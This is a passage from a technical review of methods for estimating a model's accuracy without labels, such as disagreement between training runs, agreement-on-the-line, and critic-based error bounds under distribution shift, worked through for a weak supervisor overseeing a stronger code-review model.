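The theorem concerns averages over many runs, but a developer may be able to afford only two. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the relative difference between error and disagreement was about 11% for a single pair of runs and about 3% when Jiang and colleagues averaged four pairs. An ensemble of only two runs is badly calibrated, and they could not fully explain why the disagreement between two runs is still so close to the error.

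### Checking calibration requires the missing labels

Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular. Disagreement accurately estimates error if the ensemble is calibrated on the inputs in question, but measuring that calibration requires the inputs' true labels, and someone who has the labels can count the errors directly. Checking calibration on older, labeled data helps only if calibration stays the same on the new data.

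To test this, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured calibration on its test set and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened on both as they included inputs with higher disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. ImageNet and PACS gave similar results. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the inputs on which the runs disagree most, which are the ones a developer is most likely to worry about.

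The same experiments also partly supported the method. Error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two leveled off even as calibration continued to worsen. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the regularity is real but that the proposed calibration measures don't explain it. A later section covers a related regularity, in which agreement and accuracy change together from one dataset to another.

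Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity in the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal say that Jiang's group added this caveat after seeing a draft of the critique. Jiang and colleagues write that if nobody knows in advance that calibration holds, checking it with labeled data "would defeat the purpose" of the method, but that it may be reasonable to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but the BoolQ result shows that the assumption can be badly wrong for a fine-tuned language model on a standard test set.

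Low disagreement can also result from the training method rather than from accuracy. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict numbers, and measure both error and disagreement as average squared differences. They prove that several common training methods drive disagreement between independent runs toward zero, without assuming that the models can predict the target well. One of their examples combines many small models, nearly all of them uninformative. Two independently built combinations agree closely and are both badly wrong until they happen to include a rare good model.

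### A student and its supervisor are not two runs

The proof doesn't justify estimating the model's error from how often it disagrees with the programmer, because the proof requires two answers drawn independently from the same collection of runs. The programmer and the model have different abilities and learned from different information, so they don't come from the same collection. Their answers also aren't independent, because the model learned from hers.

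The estimate can therefore be completely wrong. For a model that copies all the programmer's verdicts, the equality would give an error of 0%, when the true error is 30%, the same as hers. For a perfect model, it would give 30% instead of 0%.

### Two students trained on the same weak labels

A developer can produce a pair that does fit the theorem by training the model twice on the programmer's verdicts, with different random seeds. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kirsch and Gal cover this case. The derivation below is original and extends their result by using the programmer's verdict in place of the truth.

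Training rewards the students for matching her verdicts, so it is natural to assume that they are calibrated to those verdicts. This means that among patches that a share p of the student runs calls flawed, the programmer also calls a fraction p flawed. Two students disagree on such patches with probability 2p(1 − p), as before. A student disagrees with the programmer if she answers "flawed" and the student "safe", or the reverse, and the probability of this is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which is again 2p(1 − p). Averaging over all patches gives

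**expected disagreement between two students = expected disagreement between a student and the supervisor**

The right-hand side is the disagreement rate D. Comparing two students therefore gives an estimate of how often the programmer would disagree with the model on patches she hasn't reviewed, which may save her some work. But it doesn't help divide D into corrections and new errors.

The same disagreement rates can occur with very different student error rates. Suppose that on each of 100 patches, 80% of the students vote "flawed" and 20% vote "safe". The programmer calls 80 patches flawed and 20 safe, independently of how any particular student votes, and 20 of her verdicts are wrong. Two students then disagree 32% of the time, and so do a student and the programmer. If her mistakes are the 20 "safe" verdicts, every patch is flawed, a student's expected error is 20%, and the correction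 share q is 50%. If her mistakes are 20 of the "flawed" verdicts, only 60 patches are flawed, the expected error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 44%, and q is 12.5%.

Reading the students' disagreement as their true error is most dangerous when they copy the programmer closely. Suppose two students disagree with each other on 5% of patches, each disagrees with the programmer on 5%, and she is right on only 70%. By the earlier formula for shared errors, each student repeats her mistakes on at least 25% of patches, so each is at most 75% accurate. The equality would suggest that they are 95% accurate.

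A developer who knows the supervisor's error rate can use this as a partial check. If the students were calibrated to the truth as well as to the verdicts, their true error would also equal D. The supervisor's error can't exceed the student's error plus D, so D would have to be at least half of the supervisor's error rate, or 15% for the programmer. If D is lower, the students are not calibrated to both, but a higher D doesn't prove that they are.

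### Random and systematic mistakes in the labels

Whether students match the weak labels in this way depends on the kind of mistake and on how long they train. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to separate animals from objects after relabeling a random 30% of the cats as objects. Once trained to fit every training label, the network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its classifications of other animals were largely unaffected.

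If two such networks each mislabeled a random 30% of cats, independently of each other, they would disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cats. Each would also disagree with equally noisy labels on 42% of new cats, as the derivation predicts. But each network would actually be wrong on only 30%, so disagreement would overstate the true error.

Systematic mistakes have the opposite effect. If the programmer calls every long patch flawed and both students learn to do the same, the students never disagree about long patches, no matter how many of them are safe.

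Students trained for less time may not learn the mistakes in the labels. Nakkiran and Bansal found that a network whose training was stopped early did not reproduce the 30% error on cats. In the ideal case, two such networks would classify every cat as an animal. They would never disagree with each other about cats, but each would differ from the noisy labels on 30% of them, and each difference would be a correction. Perfect agreement between students can therefore mean either that they copied all of the supervisor's systematic mistakes or that they corrected all of the random ones.

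A developer can distinguish these two cases without true labels by also comparing the students with the supervisor. Students that copied her agree with her as well as with each other, while students that corrected her agree only with each other. But the second pattern can also appear when the students are wrong, because two students that start from the same pretrained model may share a misconception and both contradict the supervisor on patches she judged correctly.

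## Estimating accuracy on new data from patterns of agreement

Disagreement between two runs can badly underestimate error when the data change, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests on sketches. Another method uses true labels for the old data and assumes that agreement and accuracy change in the same way from the old data to the new. It doesn't need the disagreement rate to equal the error rate.

### One line for accuracy and agreement

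The method builds on a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They plotted the accuracy of many models trained for the same task on new data against their accuracy on the old data. For many changes in the data, the points lie close to a straight line, so accuracy on the old data predicts accuracy on the new. But finding this line requires labels for the new data.

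Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to get the line without those labels. For each pair of neural networks, they plotted how often the two agreed on the old data and on the new. The agreement rates lay on a line whenever the accuracies did, and only then, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. A poor fit among the agreement rates is therefore a sign that the developer should not trust the estimate.

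The lines are straighter on a probit scale, because accuracies bunch together as they approach 100%. The probit, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Φ reverses the conversion.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect at least three models for the task, preferably many more, with a range of accuracies.
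2. For every pair, measure how often the two models agree on the old data and on the new data.
3. Convert all the agreement rates with Φ⁻¹.
4. Fit a line to the converted rates: **Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(old agreement) + b**
5. Measure each model's accuracy on the labeled old data and apply the same line: **estimated new accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b)**

One new dataset, CIFAR-10C Snow, adds artificial snow to the CIFAR-10 pictures. An accuracy of 95% on the original pictures converts to 1.645. The agreement line maps 1.645 to about 0.99, which gives an estimate of 84.0% on the snowy pictures. The line fitted to the true accuracies maps 1.645 to about 0.97, or 83.3%. Leaving out the labels shifts the prediction by only 0.7 percentage points.

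Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by at most about 2%. The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, or on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

### Two ways to use the line

The five steps describe the simpler version of the algorithm, ALine-S. Suppose a developer has three models that classify patches. She has true labels for short patches, on which models A, B and C are 90%, 85% and 80% accurate, but none for long patches. She measures these agreement rates:

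| Pair | Agreement on short patches | Agreement on long patches |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86% | 78% |
| A and C | 81% | 72% |
| B and C | 78% | 69% |

After conversion, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.90 and an intercept of about −0.20. For model A, Φ⁻¹(90%) is 1.28, and 0.90 × 1.28 − 0.20 = 0.95, which converts back to 83%. The estimates for B and C are 77% and 71%.

ALine-D uses each pair's own agreement on the new data. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept b. For two models i and j this leaves

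**average Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(old agreement)]**

where each average is over the two models. For A and B, the average converted accuracy on short patches is 1.16 and the converted agreement is 1.08. The difference of 0.08, multiplied by the slope, is 0.07. Adding this to the converted agreement on long patches, 0.77, gives 0.84 as the average for the pair. The other two pairs supply two more equations, and together the three give estimates of 83%, 77% and 71% again. With more than three models there are more equations than unknowns, so the algorithm finds the accuracies that fit them best.

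ALine-S and ALine-D differ more when some pairs of models lie off the line. ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with the same accuracy on the old data. If the slope is positive, it also ranks models in the order of their accuracy on the old data. ALine-D can give a lower estimate to a model that agrees unusually little with the others on the new data.

### Models that start from the same pretrained weights

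Baek and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, often for hundreds of passes through the data. Pretrained students change much less during training. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether the pattern survives in such models. They started many training runs from one pretrained model and varied one source of randomness at a time:

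- the starting weights of a new output layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer;
- the order of the training examples;
- the subset of the training data that each run used, normally 10%.

In all three cases, the accuracies and the agreements each lay on a line, but only the random output layers reliably made the two lines match. The table gives the average error of ALine-D relative to the true score, so estimating 55% when the truth is 50% counts as an error of 10%. SQuAD-Shifts tests question answering on text from new sources and is scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

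| New data | Random output layers | Random data order | Random data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C pictures | 14.64% | 37.01% | 35.85% |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon reviews | 6.34% | 10.30% | 16.21% |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit posts | 3.48% | 9.59% | 13.94% |
| SNLI | 11.70% | 15.40% | 15.50% |

Runs that differed only in data order or data subset agreed too often on the new data. Their agreement line was close to the diagonal (a = 1, b = 0), which predicts no drop in accuracy. The resulting error is dangerous because it overstates the model's accuracy.

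One exception was GPT2-Medium tested on SNLI with only its output layer trained, where random subsets gave a slightly lower error than random output layers (5.3% versus 5.9%). Another was GPT-2 writing out its answers instead of selecting them from a passage, where all three sources of randomness worked. Models that generate text this way don't need a new output layer, so the researchers randomized a small set of added weights instead. Saxena and colleagues have no theory that explains why the output layer matters so much elsewhere.

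They also combined runs from different pretrained language models, ranging from OPT-125M to Llama 2 7B. The models' accuracies all followed one line, and their agreements matched it, even though the models had learned from different text collections. Differently pretrained image models sometimes follow different lines.

The next table compares ALine-S with two alternatives, using models with random output layers and, for the language tasks, several pretrained models. The first uses agreement directly as the accuracy estimate, as in the equality from the previous section. The second, average thresholded confidence, chooses a confidence cutoff on the old data and estimates accuracy as the share of new answers above that cutoff.

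| New data | ALine-S | Agreement read as accuracy | Confidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 pictures | 1.99% | 16.95% | 2.60% |
| ImageNetV2 pictures | 8.43% | 22.21% | 3.02% |
| Satellite images from new times and regions | 7.29% | 141.31% | 12.17% |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon reviews | 4.93% | 26.46% | 24.35% |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit posts | 3.48% | 26.56% | 19.06% |
| SNLI | 2.10% | 2.50% | 6.30% |

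On the satellite images, using agreement as the estimate of accuracy gave an error larger than the true accuracy, while estimates from the line had an average error of about 7%. Pretrained models often agree with each other far more than they are correct, and the line can correct for this as long as the same relationship holds on the old and new data. ALine-S was more accurate than the confidence cutoff on 14 of the 16 datasets or groups of datasets in the full comparison.

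That comparison excludes changes in the data for which the agreements fitted a line poorly. Saxena and colleagues required an R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, above 0.95. A developer can apply the same rule, because computing this R² takes no new labels. The rule is useful because ALine's estimates can be far off when the fit is poor. On CIFAR-10 pictures with one kind of artificial noise, R² was 0.85 and the two versions of ALine were off by 57% and 66%. On iWildCam, with the same R², they were off by 25% and 22%. But on Camelyon17, which had the lowest R², 0.59, they were off by only 6% and 10%, so a developer cannot tell from a poor fit how large the error will be.

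### Broader tests and newer language models

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement-on-the-line with nine other label-free methods on 29 new datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect order and −1 a reversed one. Agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. It scored 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and about 0.81 on each of the two text datasets, but only 0.508 on iWildCam. On Camelyon17 it scored −0.637, so the models with the highest estimates tended to be among the least accurate.

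A method can rank models perfectly and still get their accuracies wrong, for example by overestimating every model by 20 points. Yu and colleagues also found that most of the methods did worse on one image dataset when they switched to a larger network. This is discouraging for weak-to-strong generalization, where the student is the larger model.

No published work appears to have fitted agreement lines to the chatbots and reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest test in the 2024 study used versions of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pretraining, with no further training on the test tasks. Their scores on old and new data were only weakly related, and so were their rates of agreement with one another. Developers often use current models this way, giving them instructions instead of training a new output layer.

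Several recent studies test related methods on language models:

- Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, had large language models predict the mistakes of four text classifiers across 15 domains. The resulting rankings of the domains were more reliable when the classifiers' true accuracy varied more between domains, and when the predicted mistakes matched the real ones. This orders the domains by difficulty but doesn't measure accuracy in any of them.
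- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) derives a model's confidence from agreement among its own repeated answers. When the researchers fitted the method on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it in others, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. Average confidence would then estimate overall accuracy to within about 8 points on average. The method's formal guarantee no longer applies when the data change, and a variant that had looked strong on familiar data did worse on new datasets.

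Language models also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On a scale that discounts chance agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another and 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 42 language models that graded text by subjective criteria. Most of the gap disappeared for the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

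Agreement-on-the-line can still work when agreement is high, because the line can correct for a gap between agreement and accuracy that is already present in the old data. But the estimate will be too high if that gap widens on the new data. For example, if models share few mistakes on questions with verifiable answers and many on questions of judgment, a line based on accuracy on the first kind will overestimate accuracy on the second.

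### What a weak-to-strong setting would have to supply

To apply the method to the programmer's model, a developer would need a varied set of students that lie on the same line. Random output layers may supply the variety, but the students must also range in accuracy. Saxena and colleagues got this range by stopping training at different times. That is riskier with weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that a student's accuracy can rise and then fall as it learns its supervisor's mistakes, and students stopped before the peak may not lie on the same line as those stopped after it.

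Training on wrong labels can make the line slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the correct label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new. The relationship was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all the corrupted labels, for instance because training stopped early. The wrong labels were random, so the experiment doesn't show what systematic mistakes like the programmer's would do.

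The supervisor may not lie on the students' line either. If a student does better than the supervisor on the old data but worse on the new data, no line with a positive slope can pass through both, because such a line preserves the order of the models. The results of Jeon and colleagues make such a reversal plausible.

The developer also needs true labels for the old data. Getting them may be realistic if the old patches are short enough for experts to verify and the new ones are too long for anyone to check. The estimate then depends on the relationship between agreement and accuracy staying the same as the patches become harder.

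Finally, the method requires the students' errors to become less alike when accuracy falls on the new data, so that agreement falls too. Suppose two students are each 90% accurate on short patches and agree on 86% of them. They disagree on the other 14%, so by the earlier formula they share errors on 3%. On long patches their accuracy falls to 70%, but they share all the additional mistakes, perhaps because both learned the programmer's distrust of long patches. Shared errors rise to 23%, and agreement stays at 86%. If other pairs behave in the same way, the agreement line is the diagonal and the method estimates an accuracy of 90%. The fit would be perfect, so R² would not reveal that the estimate is 20 percentage points too high.

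If all these conditions hold, the estimate can supply the missing correction share, q. Rearranging the identity for two-answer tasks gives

**q = 1/2 + (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / 2D**

If the line predicts that the model is 83% accurate on long patches, the programmer is known to be right on 70% of them, and the two disagree on 25%, then q is 0.50 + 0.13/0.50 = 76%. If the model's true accuracy is 78%, q is 66%, so a 5-point error in estimated accuracy produces a 10-point error in q.

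### When the old labels are weak labels

Suppose no one has true labels for the old patches, and the developer uses the programmer's verdicts instead. The "old accuracy" in step 5 is then only the model's rate of agreement with her. If she behaves like another model on the agreement line, the developer can use the line to predict how often she and the model will agree on the new patches.

With the slope of 0.90 and intercept of −0.20 from the earlier example, 90% agreement on the old patches predicts 83% on the new ones, so D is 17%. If the programmer is right on 70% of the new patches, the model's accuracy could be anything from 53% to 87%. The developer can test the prediction by having the programmer judge some new patches. But finding 83% agreement would only confirm that the programmer's agreement with the model follows the line, and the model's accuracy would be as uncertain as before.

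A developer who knows the error rate of the old labels can sometimes correct for it. If a share e of two-answer labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the model's own, then

**old accuracy = (agreement with the labels − e) / (1 − 2e)**

With e = 10%, a model that matches 82% of the labels has an accuracy of 0.72/0.80 = 90%, and the developer can apply the line to that figure. However, a model that learned from the same supervisor is unlikely to meet the condition, because it may have learned her mistakes. If it matches 95% of the labels, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 106%. The result exceeds 100% whenever the model agrees with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, which Burns and colleagues often observed in their students.

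## When a change in the data breaks the estimate

An agreement line gives the right accuracy on long patches only if agreement and accuracy change together, and nobody can confirm that without true verdicts on those patches. More generally, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method relying on unlabeled new data needs some assumption about how the data changed.

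### Why no method works for every change

The proof gives the developer far more information than anyone has in practice. She knows the old inputs and their correct labels exactly, and she knows how often every possible input occurs in the new data. She lacks only the correct answers for the new inputs. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that two accounts of the new answers, P and Q, both fit everything she knows but differ on some inputs.
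2. Construct a model that answers "safe" wherever P makes "flawed" more likely than Q does, and "flawed" wherever P makes it less likely. Its other answers don't matter.
3. On every input where the accounts differ, this model is more likely to be wrong if P is true. Its overall error is therefore higher under P than under Q.
4. The developer's data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate in both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one.

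Suppose that 40 of 100 long patches use a new encryption library that never appears in short patches. If the library has a security hole, all 40 are flawed; otherwise, all 40 are safe. A model that calls them all safe makes 40 mistakes in the first case and none in the second. But a model that calls 20 of them flawed makes 20 mistakes either way, so the developer can sometimes know a particular model's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The theorem rules out a method that works for every model.

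### Assumptions that restore an answer

Garg and colleagues discuss two common assumptions that make the new accuracy computable. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance that a given input is flawed stays the same, and every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. The developer can then reweight the model's old mistakes:

**new error = average over old inputs of (new frequency of the input / old frequency) × (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if right)**

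If one kind of patch becomes twice as common, each old mistake on it counts twice.

Under label shift, the share of flawed patches changes, but flawed and safe patches each look the same as before. Each label's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one. The developer can usually infer the new frequencies from the mix of new inputs.

These assumptions can lead to different answers from the same data. Suppose that half of the old patches are flawed, and that 90% of the flawed ones and 30% of the safe ones touch network code. The model calls a patch flawed exactly when it touches network code. The share of patches that touch network code rises from 60% in the old data to 78% in the new data.

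| | Old data | New data under covariate shift | New data under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that touch network code | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Flawed patches | 50% | 61% | 80% |
| Model's error | 20% | 22% | 14% |

The model has become worse under one assumption and better under the other. The developer can observe only the first row in the new data, and she can't determine from it which assumption is correct.

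### Misleading cues

Some changes in the data cause models to make the same mistakes. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 image classifiers on each of several datasets. In one kind of dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could often get the right answer from the background. These pairings typically made up 90% of the old pictures but only half of the new ones. A model that is right on 95% of the pictures with the usual background and 45% of the rest scores 90% on the old data but only 70% on the new.

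With such cues, the models' accuracies on old and new data lay on a curve instead of a straight line, even on the probit scale. The curve bent more when the researchers strengthened the cue and kept the number of training pictures fixed. Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did worse on the minority.

In datasets without a misleading cue, agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly. In datasets with such a cue, the agreement rates formed a separate curve above the accuracy curve, so estimates based on agreement were systematically too high. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the same cue and so made similar errors, which raised their agreement.

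Unlabeled data show only part of the problem. A developer can see that the agreement rates follow a curve and decide not to fit a straight line. But she can't see how far below them the accuracy curve lies, so fitting a curve to the agreement rates would still overestimate accuracy.

Wrong training labels can make a misleading cue more harmful. Sanyal and colleagues used handwritten digits whose color was a clue to the answer to reproduce the downward-sloping line they had seen with satellite images. A student of a weak supervisor may face both problems, because its labels contain errors and the supervisor may also rely on a misleading cue.

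### Scattered accuracies and mismatched lines

On Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, networks with the same accuracy on the old data varied widely in accuracy on the new data. Baek and colleagues found that a straight line relating old-data results to new-data results accounted for only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. For the wildlife photographs in iWildCam, the figures were 74% and 42%. On the six main datasets where the pattern held, all the figures were above 97%. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a developer can therefore see from the scattered agreement rates that the accuracy estimate may be unreliable.

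However, the two lines can differ even when both fit well. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected set of pictures in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, both lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. But the agreement line had a slope of 0.84 and the accuracy line a slope of 0.77, a statistically significant difference. For a network that is 95% accurate on the original pictures, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on the new ones and the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. The developer would overestimate accuracy by 4 percentage points and couldn't detect the error from the unlabeled data.

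### Differences that the measurements leave out

Methods that reweight old results can adjust only for differences they can measure. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They used MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of those problems. The simple alterations keep a problem's underlying logic, while the hard ones change it.

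The researchers applied a standard adjustment that combines reweighting with a prediction of the model's loss on the new problems. It overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both altered sets, especially the hard one. To compute the weights, the method converts each problem into a list of numbers, so it misses any difference lost in the conversion and any factor outside the text, such as who wrote the problem.

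How large the shift looked in the unlabeled problems depended on how the researchers represented them. With older language models such as BERT, the original and hard problems seemed to overlap almost perfectly, while GPT-4.1's representation showed a large difference. A developer who checked for a shift with one of the older models would have found almost none, although the problems' logic had changed.

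Lin and colleagues propose adding an allowance for the missing factors:

**worst-case loss = adjusted estimate + k × σ × ν**

Here σ measures how badly the representation predicts the model's loss on the old data, and ν grows as the old and new data look more different. The developer can compute both, but she doesn't know k, the strength of the missing factors. To choose a plausible value, she can hide some features she has and measure how much the result changes. With a large enough k, the worst case equaled GPT-4.1's true performance on MATH-Perturb, but finding that k required the true answers.

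### A worst-case bound from a critic

A developer who would rather underestimate accuracy than overestimate it can use a more cautious method. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the fact that a model's error is its rate of disagreement with the truth. It follows that

new error = old error + (disagreement with the truth on new data − disagreement with the truth on old data)

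The term in brackets is unknown, so they replace the truth with a second classifier, the critic. They train it to agree with the model on the old inputs and to disagree as much as possible on the new ones. The critic shows how wrong the model could be on the new data if the truth were some other simple rule that fits the old data about as well.

The critic is a linear classifier that takes either the model's internal features or its output scores as input. This restriction is necessary because an unrestricted critic could learn to recognize long patches and contradict the model on all of them, and the bound would then be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics from different starting points and keep the one with the largest disagreement discrepancy, which is its disagreement with the model on new data minus its disagreement on old data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

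**new error ≤ old error + disagreement discrepancy + √[(n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]**

where n and m are the numbers of old and new inputs used for the measurement. The last term allows for sampling error. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, it is 3.4 percentage points.

Suppose the programmer's model is wrong on 10% of short patches, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of short patches and 25% of long ones. The discrepancy is 22 points, so the model's error on long patches is at most 10 + 22 + 3.4 = 35.4%, and its accuracy is at least 64.6%.

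The bound depends on one assumption, that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the truth's. This is plausible because the critic is trained to maximize the discrepancy, while the truth doesn't depend on which model the developer has. But the assumption can fail if the truth is too complicated for a linear critic to match. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so checking it directly requires the missing labels. Rosenfeld and Garg found that critics with too few features learned more slowly, so slow training may be a clue that the assumption fails, but they describe this signal as imperfect.

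They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with several training methods. The table compares the bound with Garg and colleagues' confidence cutoff from the previous section. The table leaves out domain-adversarial training, which makes a model's features for old and new data hard to tell apart.

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Cases where true error did not exceed the estimate |
|---|---|---|
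| Confidence cutoff | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic using output scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |

The confidence cutoff was closer to the truth on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. The critic using output scores overestimated accuracy in only about 1% of cases, though its estimates were typically much too low.

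With domain-adversarial training, that critic's success rate fell to 75%. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because a critic can't disagree only on new inputs if their features resemble those of old inputs. The same problem could arise if a developer trained a student to represent checkable and uncheckable tasks alike. The critic would rarely disagree with the student on the uncheckable tasks, so the bound would be low whether or not the student was accurate.

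*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) makes the bound less pessimistic where old and new data overlap. There, the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree on similar inputs, so *ODD* gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. With output scores and without domain-adversarial training, the bound's average distance from true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. The method helped little on datasets where the models' accuracy was low, probably because the old and new data overlapped little.

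Mishra and Liu also derive a version of the bound for cases where the correct labeling rule itself changes. Its extra term is the smallest combined error that any single rule available to the critic would make on the old and new data. Calculating this term requires new labels, so in practice they follow Rosenfeld and Garg in assuming that the labeling rule stays the same.

The developer must also measure the old error against true labels. If the developer has only the programmer's verdicts, the model's true old error could be as high as its disagreement with her plus her own error rate. Suppose the model disagrees with her on 10% of short patches and she is wrong on 30% of them. With the same critic, the bound rises to 10 + 30 + 22 + 3.4 = 65.4%. This guarantees an accuracy of only 34.6%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

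### From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Overseeing a strong model involves a particularly difficult change in the data. The developer has true labels for patches that experts can check, but she wants to know the model's accuracy on patches they can't check. A patch is in the old data only if experts can check it, so the two sets don't overlap in this respect, however many patches she collects.

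The covariate shift assumption then fails because some new inputs never occur in the old data, so computing their weights would require dividing by zero. Label shift is no more plausible, because it requires flaws in uncheckable patches to look like flaws in checkable ones. A flaw that arises from the interaction of a thousand files, for example, has no equivalent in a ten-line patch.

The two sets may still look similar by other measures, such as programming language or subject. This similarity could mislead the developer in the same way as the older language models' representations of MATH-Perturb. Two patches can have nearly identical features even though an expert can follow the logic of only one.

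Garg and colleagues' experiments show how much a lack of overlap can matter even in ordinary image classification. They tested networks on pictures from the same classes as the training data, but of either familiar or new subtypes. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of two label-free estimates of accuracy.

| Dataset | Disagreement of two runs, familiar subtypes | Disagreement of two runs, new subtypes | Confidence cutoff, familiar subtypes | Confidence cutoff, new subtypes |
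|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 9.9 | 23.5 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.6 | 29.6 | 10.3 | 18.3 |
| Entity-13 | 10.7 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 12.9 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

Rosenfeld and Garg included these four datasets in their own tests. Their bound doesn't require overlap, but it requires the truth to be simple enough that the critic's discrepancy can match or exceed the truth's. Nobody knows whether this holds for code that no expert can assess.

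### What easy-to-hard tests can support

A developer can test how the method handles harder tasks by hiding the true labels for the hardest patches that experts can check. She estimates the model's accuracy on those patches from the easier ones, then compares the estimate with the labels. If the method fails, she has good reason not to trust it on even harder patches. Success shows that it can handle an increase in difficulty of that size, but only among patches that someone can check.

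Success across a small gap in difficulty is weak evidence of success across a larger one. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Training transferred less well as the gap between levels widened, for several model families and sizes. The study measured the models' accuracy and did not test ways to estimate it, but a useful estimate would have to reflect such declines at levels beyond those with labels.

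Harder tasks may also differ in kind. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most ways of training on easy problems also improved results on harder problems of the same form. But when the test presented the same procedures in a different form, training barely helped or made results worse. A rehearsal with longer patches of a familiar type therefore provides little evidence about patches of an unfamiliar type.

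The test data may also lack the features that cause failures in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that draw out a language model's knowledge using either labels from an easy task or no labels at all. One task was to identify which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. Adding a character who endorsed one of the solutions at random lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points.

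Results also varied with model size. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In another test, every method was about as confident on political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed on tasks without true labels.

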